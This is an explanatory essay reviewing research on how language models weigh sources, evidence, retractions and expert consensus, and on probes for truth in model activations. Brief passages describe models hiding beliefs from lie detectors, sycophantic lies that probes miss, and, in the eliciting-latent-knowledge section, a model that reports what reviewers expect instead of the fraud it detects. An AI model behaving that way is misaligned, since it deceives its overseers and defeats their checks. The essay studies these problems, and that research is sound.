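Repeated claims should add little weight unless they are independent. Suppose a government page is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and an anonymous post is right 60% of the time. If they disagree, the odds favour the government page by (0.9/0.1)/(0.6/0.4), or 6 to 1. Five more posts that copy the first leave these odds unchanged. A model that treated all six posts as independent would multiply their odds to get 1.5⁶, or about 11.4. This is more than the government page's 9, so the model would favour the posts' answer. Schuster's remedy reduced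 the bias towards repeated claims by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences.

Models can also give too much weight to a source. According to the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, models changed their judgement of identical texts when researchers named an author, and were strongly biased against Chinese authorship. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three models, including GPT-5.2, rated the logic of comments on news headlines. Labels showing whether a human or an AI had written a comment biased the people more than the models.

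The source given for a claim should affect how much a model trusts a factual report that the reader cannot check, but not whether it judges an argument valid, since validity does not depend on who makes the argument. A model therefore has to identify when the source matters as well as which sources are reliable.

### Rating news outlets

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked six models to classify 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable. The models read the text of each site's homepage but received no definition of reliability. The researchers compared the models' classifications with those of NewsGuard, a company whose raters assess editorial standards, transparency and accuracy.

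The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites, of which Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected 35% and GPT-4o mini 32%. Among reliable sites, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that this comes from an association between extremist language and misinformation in the training text, rather than from a partisan preference. A search tool that used these ratings would leave out many reliable sources, and right-leaning ones most often.

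The models needed little information to classify the sites. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls when a model flags sites wrongly or misses sites it should flag. A perfect score is 1, and giving every site the same label would score at most 0.68. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 when given the homepage and 0.78 when given only the web address. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. The models evidently relied heavily on what they had learned about the outlets in training.

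Loru and colleagues call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. But reputation is a reasonable basis for trust, and most readers rely on it too. It does lag behind events: if a new owner sacks a newspaper's fact-checkers, a model that judges the newspaper by its name will rate it the same as before.

Ordinary readers were no better at judging news sites. The researchers had 50 people assess Italian news sites using a fixed procedure, and had AI agents follow the same steps on 27 of those sites. The people's ratings had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents identified all the unreliable sites but also rejected many reliable ones. Like professional fact-checkers, the agents gave high priority to whether a site disclosed its owners, while the people paid more attention to tone and writing style.

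### Reading the same studies as Cochrane's reviewers

Medicine allows a stricter test, because Cochrane's reviewers publish both their conclusions and the list of studies behind them. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the same studies and checked whether they reached the same conclusions. Their test, MedEvidence, contains 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome, such as the rate of strokes, is higher, lower or the same when one treatment is compared with another. A model can also answer "insufficient data", meaning the studies did not allow an analysis, or "uncertain effect", meaning the reviewers analysed the data but could not draw a conclusion.

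The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Random guessing would match them on 20%. Reasoning models had no consistent advantage, and extra training on medical text usually lowered the score. There were 53 questions that every model got wrong.

Models did better when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain, and also when the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues infer that models, unlike experts, are not sceptical enough of weak studies.

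The 92% and 41% are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because DeepSeek V3's own answers were also used to classify which studies agreed with the review. The researchers gave it one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing if the model's answer matched the review's. When a question rests on a single study, "full agreement" therefore means the model had already answered correctly from that study, so a high score is almost guaranteed.

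A lack of agreement also doesn't show that the studies were bad. Suppose four trials of equal size each find a benefit 1.5 times as large as its standard error. None is statistically significant, so a model might answer "no difference" for each. Pooling the trials halves the standard error, which makes the benefit three times as large as its standard error and clearly significant. A model that missed this would be making a statistical error rather than failing to be sceptical.

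The better evidence that the models lack scepticism comes from the questions whose right answer was "uncertain effect". All the models did poorly on these, often answering "no difference" instead. A patient given that answer could wrongly conclude that researchers had tested the treatments properly and found them about equally effective, when one could still be much better.

One such question compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for pupils who had been in contact with someone with COVID-19. The only trial found almost equal rates of infection with symptoms (a ratio of 0.96, with a margin of error from 0.75 to 1.22). DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", and all the other models also got the question wrong. The reviewers had judged the effect uncertain because the margin was wide and staff test results were missing from roughly a fifth of the schools. The question also asked about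 all infections, not just those with symptoms. The models had the full text, which included all of this information.

Models' answers could also be too uncertain. Another question was whether a surgical drain affects how often patients develop lymphocysts, which are pockets of fluid. DeepSeek V3 identified the conflict between the two studies and answered "uncertain effect", but the reviewers had pooled the results and found no difference.

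Telling models to consider the quality of the evidence did not help much. Polzak and colleagues told them to act as Cochrane reviewers, describe each study's design and population, and grade it using a table of evidence levels. The models still did worse on weaker evidence, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%. But the table ranked studies mainly by type, with randomised trials near the top, so it would not have led a model to check for missing test results. More specific instructions might work better.

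The 62.4% score is also hard to interpret because the study has no human comparison. A second team of reviewers would not have agreed with the first on every question, since reviewers apply different thresholds when they judge a study's flaws. For 215 of the 329 papers, the models saw only the abstract, which put them at a disadvantage.

Newer models have improved at some parts of the task. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found GPT-5 models indistinguishable from experts at structured extraction and appraisal of single papers on microbes and cancer. The models still needed to improve at criticising methods and spotting contradictions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 classified the quality of evidence in systematic reviews correctly only 38.8% of the time,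 compared with 32.1% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 also remained poor at recognising when there was no evidence. More recent tests, such as *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), grade how well AI agents synthesise clinical evidence, which is closer to what a review team does.

### Trials of toasters and mustard gas

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would accept absurd results that appeared to come from a clinical trial. They took 203 questions with clear answers from MedEvidence and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the studies, with a made-up word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. The rest of the text stayed the same. They tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

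When given the studies, the models mostly gave the answer that would have been right for the original treatment, whatever the substitute was. They were more likely to say that the effect was uncertain when they didn't have the studies. Even when told to be sceptical, every model answered "uncertain" on average less than 13 percentage points more often for the substitutes than for the original treatments. Some models tried to make sense of the absurd substitutes. One suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat material, possibly one that the body can absorb. Two models also received warnings from a second model that the evidence was implausible, but they still tended to accept it.

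The researchers also used a probe to track how a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, represented the word "toaster" over the course of the studies. At first, the model's activations distinguished the toaster from real treatments. After about six mentions, the probe consistently classified it as a treatment.

It is right to follow the evidence about "blirbex", because every new drug starts with an unfamiliar name and people learn from trials whether it works. Background knowledge should count for much more with a toaster. If the odds that a toaster treats high blood pressure are one to a million, and the trial results are 1,000 times as likely if it does, the odds afterwards are still only one to 1,000, so a mistake or a hoax is a far better explanation. The models were wrong to treat the two cases almost alike. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) had similarly found that models' confidence did not properly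 reflect the unreliability of evidence.

The questions asked what the supplied studies showed, so the models could have been summarising the findings without endorsing them. But they rarely added a warning, which matters because a medical chatbot that finds a fraudulent paper through search faces much the same task.

### Retracted papers

Journals sometimes retract papers after publication, usually for fraud, serious mistakes, plagiarism, duplicate publication or ethical violations. A retraction notice is public and usually prominent, so it should be one of the easiest signs of poor quality to notice.

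In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) chose 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections or other problems. GPT-4o mini evaluated the quality of each paper 30 times from its title and abstract. None of the 6,510 evaluations mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The model's scores for 73% of the papers averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading") on the British scale for research quality.

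The researchers had also accidentally submitted two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and the model gave these an average of just over one star. It could evidently take a notice into account when it was in the text, but it did not connect a paper with a notice published elsewhere.

Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive, and only 1% called the claim false. The model endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil of this species was a forgery and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. Its answers were more cautious on prominent health topics, such as ivermectin for COVID-19. A retracted claim can still be true, so not all the positive answers were wrong.

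The model may have failed to mention the retractions only because nobody asked about them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three downloadable models directly, without web access. They recognised only 12–18% of 161 well-known retracted papers, and the reasons they gave for the retractions were usually wrong. When given the full text of papers that had not been retracted, they wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.11% of their usable answers.

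Even so, a user learns little from a model's answer about whether a paper has been retracted. Suppose that two papers in 1,000 have been retracted and a model flags 15% of them. Out of a million papers, it will flag 300 correctly and about 1,100 wrongly, so only about one in five flagged papers will have been retracted. For a paper it does not flag, the chance of a retraction falls only from 0.2% to 0.17%.

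Thelwall also asked whether the models could find the faults themselves. Gemma 3 reported "clear errors" in at least 97% of the papers from every journal tested, and the other two models did so in most papers. In a rough check of 30 papers, some of these errors were imaginary, others were trivial, and only two were both plausible and serious. Human reviewers miss most of the errors that researchers plant in papers, but a model that reports errors in nearly every paper is no better at separating good papers from bad.

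Web access lets a model check whether a paper has been retracted, but the model still has to do so. In a study described in a press report in the AI Incident Database, researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Chatbots were also unreliable at finding the retracted papers in a list of references, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Models can also miss corrections to news stories. Several chatbots gave Full Fact false claims both before and after it published articles debunking those claims.

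A chatbot's developer could solve much of this problem with a simple program that checks every cited paper against Retraction Watch's database of retracted and questionable papers, which the publishers' organisation Crossref distributes. The check would not remove what a model had already learned from a retracted paper in training. Scholars would also benefit from this check, since they continue to cite retracted papers, mostly with approval.

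### Summaries that drop the qualifications

A model can also misrepresent a sound paper by leaving out its limits. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the original texts, even when asked to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases. Newer models tended to be worse, but all ten date from 2025 or earlier.

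A paper might report that a drug reduced pain in 80 middle-aged men over six weeks. A summary that says the drug "reduces pain" extends the result to women, older people and long-term use. Every word in the summary comes from the paper, so a reader who checks the citation may not notice that these limits are missing.

These losses can build up when one model summarises papers and a second model combines the summaries. If each step has a 40% chance of dropping an important qualification, 36% of qualifications survive both. The second model cannot restore what the first left out unless it checks the original papers.

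### Knowing what not to read

Some judgements about sources may not be written down anywhere. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) argues that scientists learn what to read and what to ignore by spending years among other specialists. This tacit knowledge lets them dismiss most fringe papers without working through the arguments. Language models have had no such contact. On this account, they mostly give mainstream answers because mainstream science dominates the technical text on the internet.

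To demonstrate the danger, the researchers built two customised versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-5.1. They gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online archive of unorthodox science, and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. One version covered gravitational waves and the other the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists cannot yet explain why the constant has this value. Ordinary ChatGPT gave that answer, while the fringe version listed several supposed explanations, including the golden ratio and the geometry of packed spheres.

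Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the fringe version 1.4. Both gave fluent answers, and the non-physicist researchers would have needed help to tell which was right.

This shows how easily someone can make a chatbot misleading, but it provides little evidence about tacit knowledge. The fringe versions followed their instructions, and a physicist told to summarise ten viXra papers as if they were authoritative might produce something similar. Ordinary ChatGPT gave largely correct answers. A better test would mix unlabelled fringe papers with mainstream ones and ask the model which to rely on. The model might do well, because specialists' neglect of fringe work is visible in text; few respected papers cite it, for instance.

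In another test, which comes closer to their point, Collins and colleagues asked several models to write up a discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. LIGO had supposedly detected a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000. Only one or two of the models noticed that the neutron star was too heavy, as the limit is about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the pair's gravitational waves would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. The models may have known more than they wrote, because they weren't asked to check the discovery, but a specialist would probably have objected anyway.

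### Faults that a faithful reader inherits

Peer review is fallible, so a model that always favoured peer-reviewed papers over other text would repeat the papers' mistakes. Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate published findings in the social and behavioural sciences and succeeded for only about half. Journals do not normally retract a paper because a replication has failed, so a model that checked for retractions would still rely on most of the findings that did not replicate.

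Failed replications can also be hard to find. Suppose 300 papers cite a striking result as fact and 20 cite the study that failed to reproduce it. A model that weighs claims by how often they appear will favour the original result by 15 to 1. Retrieval may not help if the search ranks the original paper first.

Publication bias does more damage, because the contrary evidence may never appear in print. Imagine many teams testing a treatment that improves patients' scores by 2 points on average. Chance makes each team's estimate vary, with a standard error of 1.5 points. A result is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 1.5, or about 2.9 points. If journals publish only significant results, about 27% of the studies appear, and their average is

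2 + 1.5 × *φ*(0.63)/(1 − Φ(0.63)) ≈ 3.9 points

where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area to its left. The published literature therefore nearly doubles the benefit, although every team did honest work and every paper reported its data correctly.

A model that summarized all these papers without error would give a benefit of about 3.9 points. Including more of them would make the estimate look more precise but would not bring it closer to 2. Consulting several models would not help either, since they would all draw on the same papers. Even if the treatment did nothing, a few studies would find a significant benefit by chance, and those would be the ones published.

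Experts read the same literature, but they have ways to look for studies missing from it. Researchers register many clinical trials in advance, so reviewers can find trials that finished but were never published and ask for the results. Reviewers can also check whether small published studies report much larger benefits than large ones. Small studies need a bigger effect to reach statistical significance, so this pattern may mean that small studies that found less benefit went unpublished. Under GRADE, reviewers can then lower their rating of the certainty of the evidence.

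Missing studies may explain some of the models' mistakes on MedEvidence. The models received only the studies that a review had included, so they had no information about missing ones, even if these were part of the reviewers' reason for doubt. An AI agent with access to trial registries could search for unpublished trials. Researchers could test whether models can detect the problem by removing the unfavourable trials from a complete set and checking whether a model becomes less confident in the rest.

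## Do models represent truth separately from what people commonly say?

A model trained to predict human text could learn to track what is true, what experts accept or what most people say. These usually agree, as they do on whether Paris is in France, so a correct answer does not show which one the model tracks. They differ when a misconception is popular or the experts are wrong. Researchers have tested models on popular misconceptions and searched for a representation of truth in models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

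### Falsehoods learned by imitation

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a false belief, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A model can answer these falsely because it predicts human text well, an error Lin and colleagues call an imitative falsehood. The best version of GPT-3 avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

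Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The form of the questions does not explain this trend, because larger models did better on questions that were worded the same way but did not involve a misconception. The 58% figure is not a general rate of accuracy, because the researchers produced 437 of the questions by testing drafts on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly.

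Models released soon afterwards did better, though Lin and colleagues still found a large gap between them and the person. Yang and colleagues found that the leading models of 2026 seldom accept simple falsehoods, even under pressure. TruthfulQA is now a weak test of new models, because its questions and answers have been public since 2021 and a model may have memorised them. A model may also reject a myth only because raters preferred answers that rejected it, which is one reason to look at its activations.

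### How a probe works

To build a linear probe for truth, researchers leave the model unchanged and train a simple classifier on its activations:

1. Collect statements and label them true or false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, or stage of the computation. They usually take them from the end of the statement, where the model has processed all of it. This gives a list *x* of thousands of numbers.
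3. Choose weights *θ* and a constant *b* so that *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ*·*x* + *b*)) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. (*θ*·*x* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results.)
4. Test the probe on other statements.

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and statements further along it get a higher *p*. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that a very simple direction works well. It is the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. Suppose there are only two activations, which average (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The direction is then (2, −1). A new statement with activations (3, 2) differs from the midpoint of the two averages, (2, 1.5), by (1, 0.5), so its score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and *p* is 82%.

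Marks and Tegmark used short, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models they studied, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words, even though the two kinds of statement have little in common apart from being true or false.

The probes also detected more than how likely a sentence was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model rated "France" the most probable country, although it makes the sentence false. Among negated statements about Spanish words, true statements tended to be less probable than false ones (a correlation of −0.89 between truth and probability). Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true from false on some sets of negated statements.

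Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model used the direction by shifting its activations along that direction while it labelled translations as true or false. They scored the effect so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant that the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it labelled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction based on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, and 0.97 for the opposite shift, which made the model label true statements "false". A direction based on likely and unlikely text still scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though its probe classified true and false statements poorly, so a successful shift doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

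These tests do not separate truth from common belief. People who believe that Paris is in France also reject the statement that it is not, so a representation of common belief would have passed them too. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the two, because they used only uncontroversial statements.

### Searching for truth without labels

An ordinary probe depends on human labels, which include people's mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

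CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the activations for both. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. It then trains a probe that gives the two texts probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, by minimising the average of

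[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, since a probe that always output 0.5 would otherwise have a loss of zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two of 0.5 give 0.25, and an inconsistent pair of 0.9 and 0.8 gives 1.13. CCS answers the question by averaging *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers used whichever gave the higher accuracy.

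Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. The unusual prompt may have caused the fall, because the researchers observed similar behaviour when the examples were answered correctly. The result therefore does not clearly show that the model represented the truth while giving false answers. Four of the ten datasets asked only about the topic or sentiment of a text, which has little to do with facts about the world.

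### What else the method can find

The idea behind CCS was that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet the same condition. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The feature could be "most people would answer yes" or something irrelevant.

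The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that CCS will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS and two similar methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead.

In another experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and gave Alice's opinion of each review. The probes predicted that opinion instead of the review's sentiment. As the researchers point out, the probes may only have detected whether Alice's stated opinion matched the proposed answer. A third experiment avoided this problem by never giving Alice's opinion on the question being asked. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except about companies, where a dislike of capitalism led to wrong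 answers. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, but almost half of them gave the answer Alice would have given about companies. The two similar methods mostly gave the correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict what they write. An expert consensus is likely to be at least as prominent in the training text as any one person's opinion, and its claims are mostly consistent, so even a better search for consistency could find the consensus.

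Probes trained with labels have a related weakness. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained such probes on ordinary statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell from 81–83% on scientific facts to 37–41% on their negations. Adding negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated scientific facts only to 53–60%. The probes had evidently learned something that matched truth in the original sentences but not in slightly different ones.

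Training probes on more varied statements can fix part of this. Marks and Tegmark's probes did better when trained on both statements and their opposites. Results also depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple statements got negations almost perfectly backwards in early layers but classified them well in middle layers.

Removing every feature that coincides with truth is much harder. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they know, and these tend to appear in textbooks and be accepted by scientists. If a label is wrong because the experts are wrong, a probe for "accepted by the scientific community" will fit the labels better than a probe for truth.

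### When would a representation count as a belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to some degree.

| Requirement | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, and does not depend on wording | It marks a statement and its negation as true |
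| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects | The method works for cities but not for plants |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing it makes no difference to the answers |

The last requirement excludes information that is present in a model but does not affect its answers. Levinstein and Herrmann give the analogy of an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His nephew could forecast prices accurately by reversing the uncle's tips, but the forecasts would not be the uncle's beliefs. A probe might similarly extract accurate answers that are not the model's beliefs.

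*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models' answers to related questions pass consistency checks more often, which is some evidence of coherence. The evidence on uniformity is mixed, since truth directions sometimes differ even between statements about cities and their negations.

Even a representation that met all four requirements might track expert opinion rather than truth. Suppose a model represented the share of experts who accept each claim. If each expert is consistent and has a view on every claim, these shares obey the laws of probability. For example, if 60% accept a claim, 40% accept its negation. The shares would also be accurate on settled questions, and the model could store them in the same way for every subject and use them to answer. A test that could tell truth from expert opinion would have to include claims on which the experts were wrong.

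### Probe results from 2025 and 2026

Popular misconceptions at least provide cases where truth and common belief differ. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. On misconceptions, probes identified wrong answers far better than semantic entropy or the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true. On ordinary questions, the three methods did about equally well. The gap on misconceptions makes sense, because when a model repeats a misconception every time, its outputs give no sign of the error.

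A probe that marks popular myths as false must be tracking something besides popularity. That could be truth, but it could also be what experts and reference works accept, since they supply the labels, or a quirk of the dataset. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset did little better than chance on others. Probes trained on several datasets together ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 73% to 91% of the time.

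*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain on TruthfulQA. Five small models chose the right option on 28.7–39.5% of questions when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers, and on 72.1–81.2% when the researchers used a direction computed from 50 labelled examples. The correct answer to a question about a myth is often a denial, so the direction may partly reflect the style of the right answers. This direction was also nearly at right angles to the one for ordinary science questions, which did not transfer to TruthfulQA. The paper has also appeared under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so these gains are best treated as provisional.

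Other studies confirm that probes work on some kinds of text and not others. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for medical answers mostly kept working when the language changed between formal and informal, but not when statements were negated or the dataset changed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in a large Llama model, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. The probes transferred better in models that had not yet been post-trained. Post-training therefore seems to separate how a model represents what pleases the user from how it represents what is true. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, including sycophantic lies.

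Detectors face a harder test when a model hides a belief. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs and checked that the beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that had worked on models told to lie did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning stayed accurate (82%), and it had an advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

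### How a truth direction could arise

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation of why predicting text would produce a truth direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that distinguishes the two kinds of text can better predict the next statement. They reproduced this in a very small network, which first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

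If truth directions usually arise this way, they depend on which statements tend to appear together, and they could reject popular myths while still containing experts' errors. A belief in lucky charms often appears alongside other superstitions, which would help a model classify it as false. A mistake shared by a whole scientific field appears in careful papers surrounded by correct statements, so a model would probably classify it as true.

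### Reporting knowledge or predicting human judgement

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a general form of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions by rewarding answers that people judge correct. The model could learn to report what it knows, or it could learn to predict what a person would conclude. Both strategies earn the same reward whenever the person reaches the right conclusion.

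A model might examine the raw data of a drug trial and detect that someone invented half the patients, while the human reviewers see only a tidy summary and conclude that the drug works. A model that has learned to report what it detects would flag the invented patients, but one that has learned to predict the reviewers' judgement would report that the drug works, and the reviewers would reward it for agreeing. Testing the model on more questions of the kind that reviewers answer correctly cannot show which strategy it has learned, because both strategies give the same answers to those questions.

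A model's agreement with expert consensus is ambiguous in the same way, because a model that predicts expert judgement will repeat the experts' mistakes even if it has the information to correct them.

### Keeping belief, knowledge and fact apart

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of 13 tasks that test whether a model can distinguish a fact from what someone thinks about it. Each task uses both true and false statements. In some tasks, the model has to verify a fact or an assertion. In others, it has to confirm what the user believes, attribute beliefs correctly to two people called James and Mary, or work out what one person knows about another's knowledge.

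Models need to treat "know" and "believe" differently. Nobody can know something false, so a user who claims to know that people use only a tenth of their brains is mistaken. But a user who claims to believe it may well believe it. If that user asks, "Do I believe this?", the correct answer is yes, and the model can add that the claim is false.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) follows up on a finding by Suzgun and colleagues that models often fail to acknowledge a user's belief when it is false. The follow-up replaced "believe" with 18 different expressions and compared instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. It concluded, as its title indicates, that phrasing matters. Some of the failures may therefore come from a habit of correcting errors, which post-training encourages, rather than from an inability to distinguish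 belief from fact.

In these failures, the model gives its own view of the facts in place of the user's belief, which is the opposite of sycophancy. The same mistake would matter when a model describes the history of science. A model asked what most geologists thought about continental drift in 1930 should answer that they rejected it, even though they were wrong.

### A test with claims that experts later rejected

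Claims that experts once accepted and later abandoned could help separate truth from expert acceptance. They would not work with a current model, because its training text includes the corrections. Telling the model to answer as though it were 1950 would not help either, because a probe might then detect the beliefs of the character the model was playing, as in the experiments with Alice.

A better test would be to train a model only on text written before a certain date, such as 1960. Researchers would fit a probe on uncontroversial statements, then apply it to claims for which the three possibilities predict different results. The table shows how each kind of probe should classify these claims.

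| Claim | Tracks truth | Tracks expert opinion | Tracks popular opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination prevents smallpox | True | True | True |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | False | False | True |
| Stress causes most stomach ulcers | False | True | True |
| The continents have drifted apart | True | False | False |

A model could not be expected to get the ulcer claim right, because the research that identified a bacterium as the main cause came decades later. Continental drift is a fairer test, because reports of matching fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic had already been published. The researchers would need many claims like this, where the text contained good evidence that most experts had discounted.

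They would also need old consensus claims that have survived. Otherwise, a probe that rejected every consensus claim would score perfectly. With 20 overturned claims and 20 surviving ones, that probe would get only half right, and so would one that always agreed with the experts.

A good score on both groups would be strong evidence that the model represented something beyond expert opinion. A poor score would be harder to interpret. The model might be representing what the experts thought, or the same evidence might have led it to the same mistake. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by retraining the model on the same evidence without the experts' verdicts and checking whether the probe's answers changed.

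Training a large model on old text alone is difficult because much less of it exists. Researchers could instead wait for experts to abandon claims after a current model's training data ends, then test the model on those claims without web access. Such reversals are uncommon, so collecting enough might take years, but the model would be as capable as the ones people use.

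## When a model contradicts the experts, which should be believed?

Experts have sometimes agreed on claims that were wrong, so when a model contradicts them, either side may be mistaken. Which side is more likely to be wrong depends on how often the experts are wrong, how often the model disputes correct claims, and whether anyone can check the answer.

### How much a dissent should count

Suppose 98% of the consensus claims in some field are right, and a model disputes 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 claims, 200 are wrong, and the model disputes 160 of them. It also disputes 490 of the 9,800 that are right. The experts are therefore wrong in 160 of the 650 disputes, or about 25%, compared with 2% of all their claims. Even when the model disagrees with them, they are still about three times as likely to be right as wrong.

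The table shows how this chance changes with the model's record and the field's. In every case, the model disputes 80% of the wrong claims.

| Share of right claims the model disputes | Consensus right 99.9% of the time | Right 98% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 8% | 31% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 25% | 64% |
| 1% | 7% | 62% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 94% | 99% |

False alarms matter more than missed errors. In the field where experts are right 98% of the time, disputing every wrong claim instead of 80% of them would raise the chance that the model is right when it disagrees with the experts only from 25% to 29%. Cutting its false alarms from 5% to 1% of correct claims would raise that chance to 62%.

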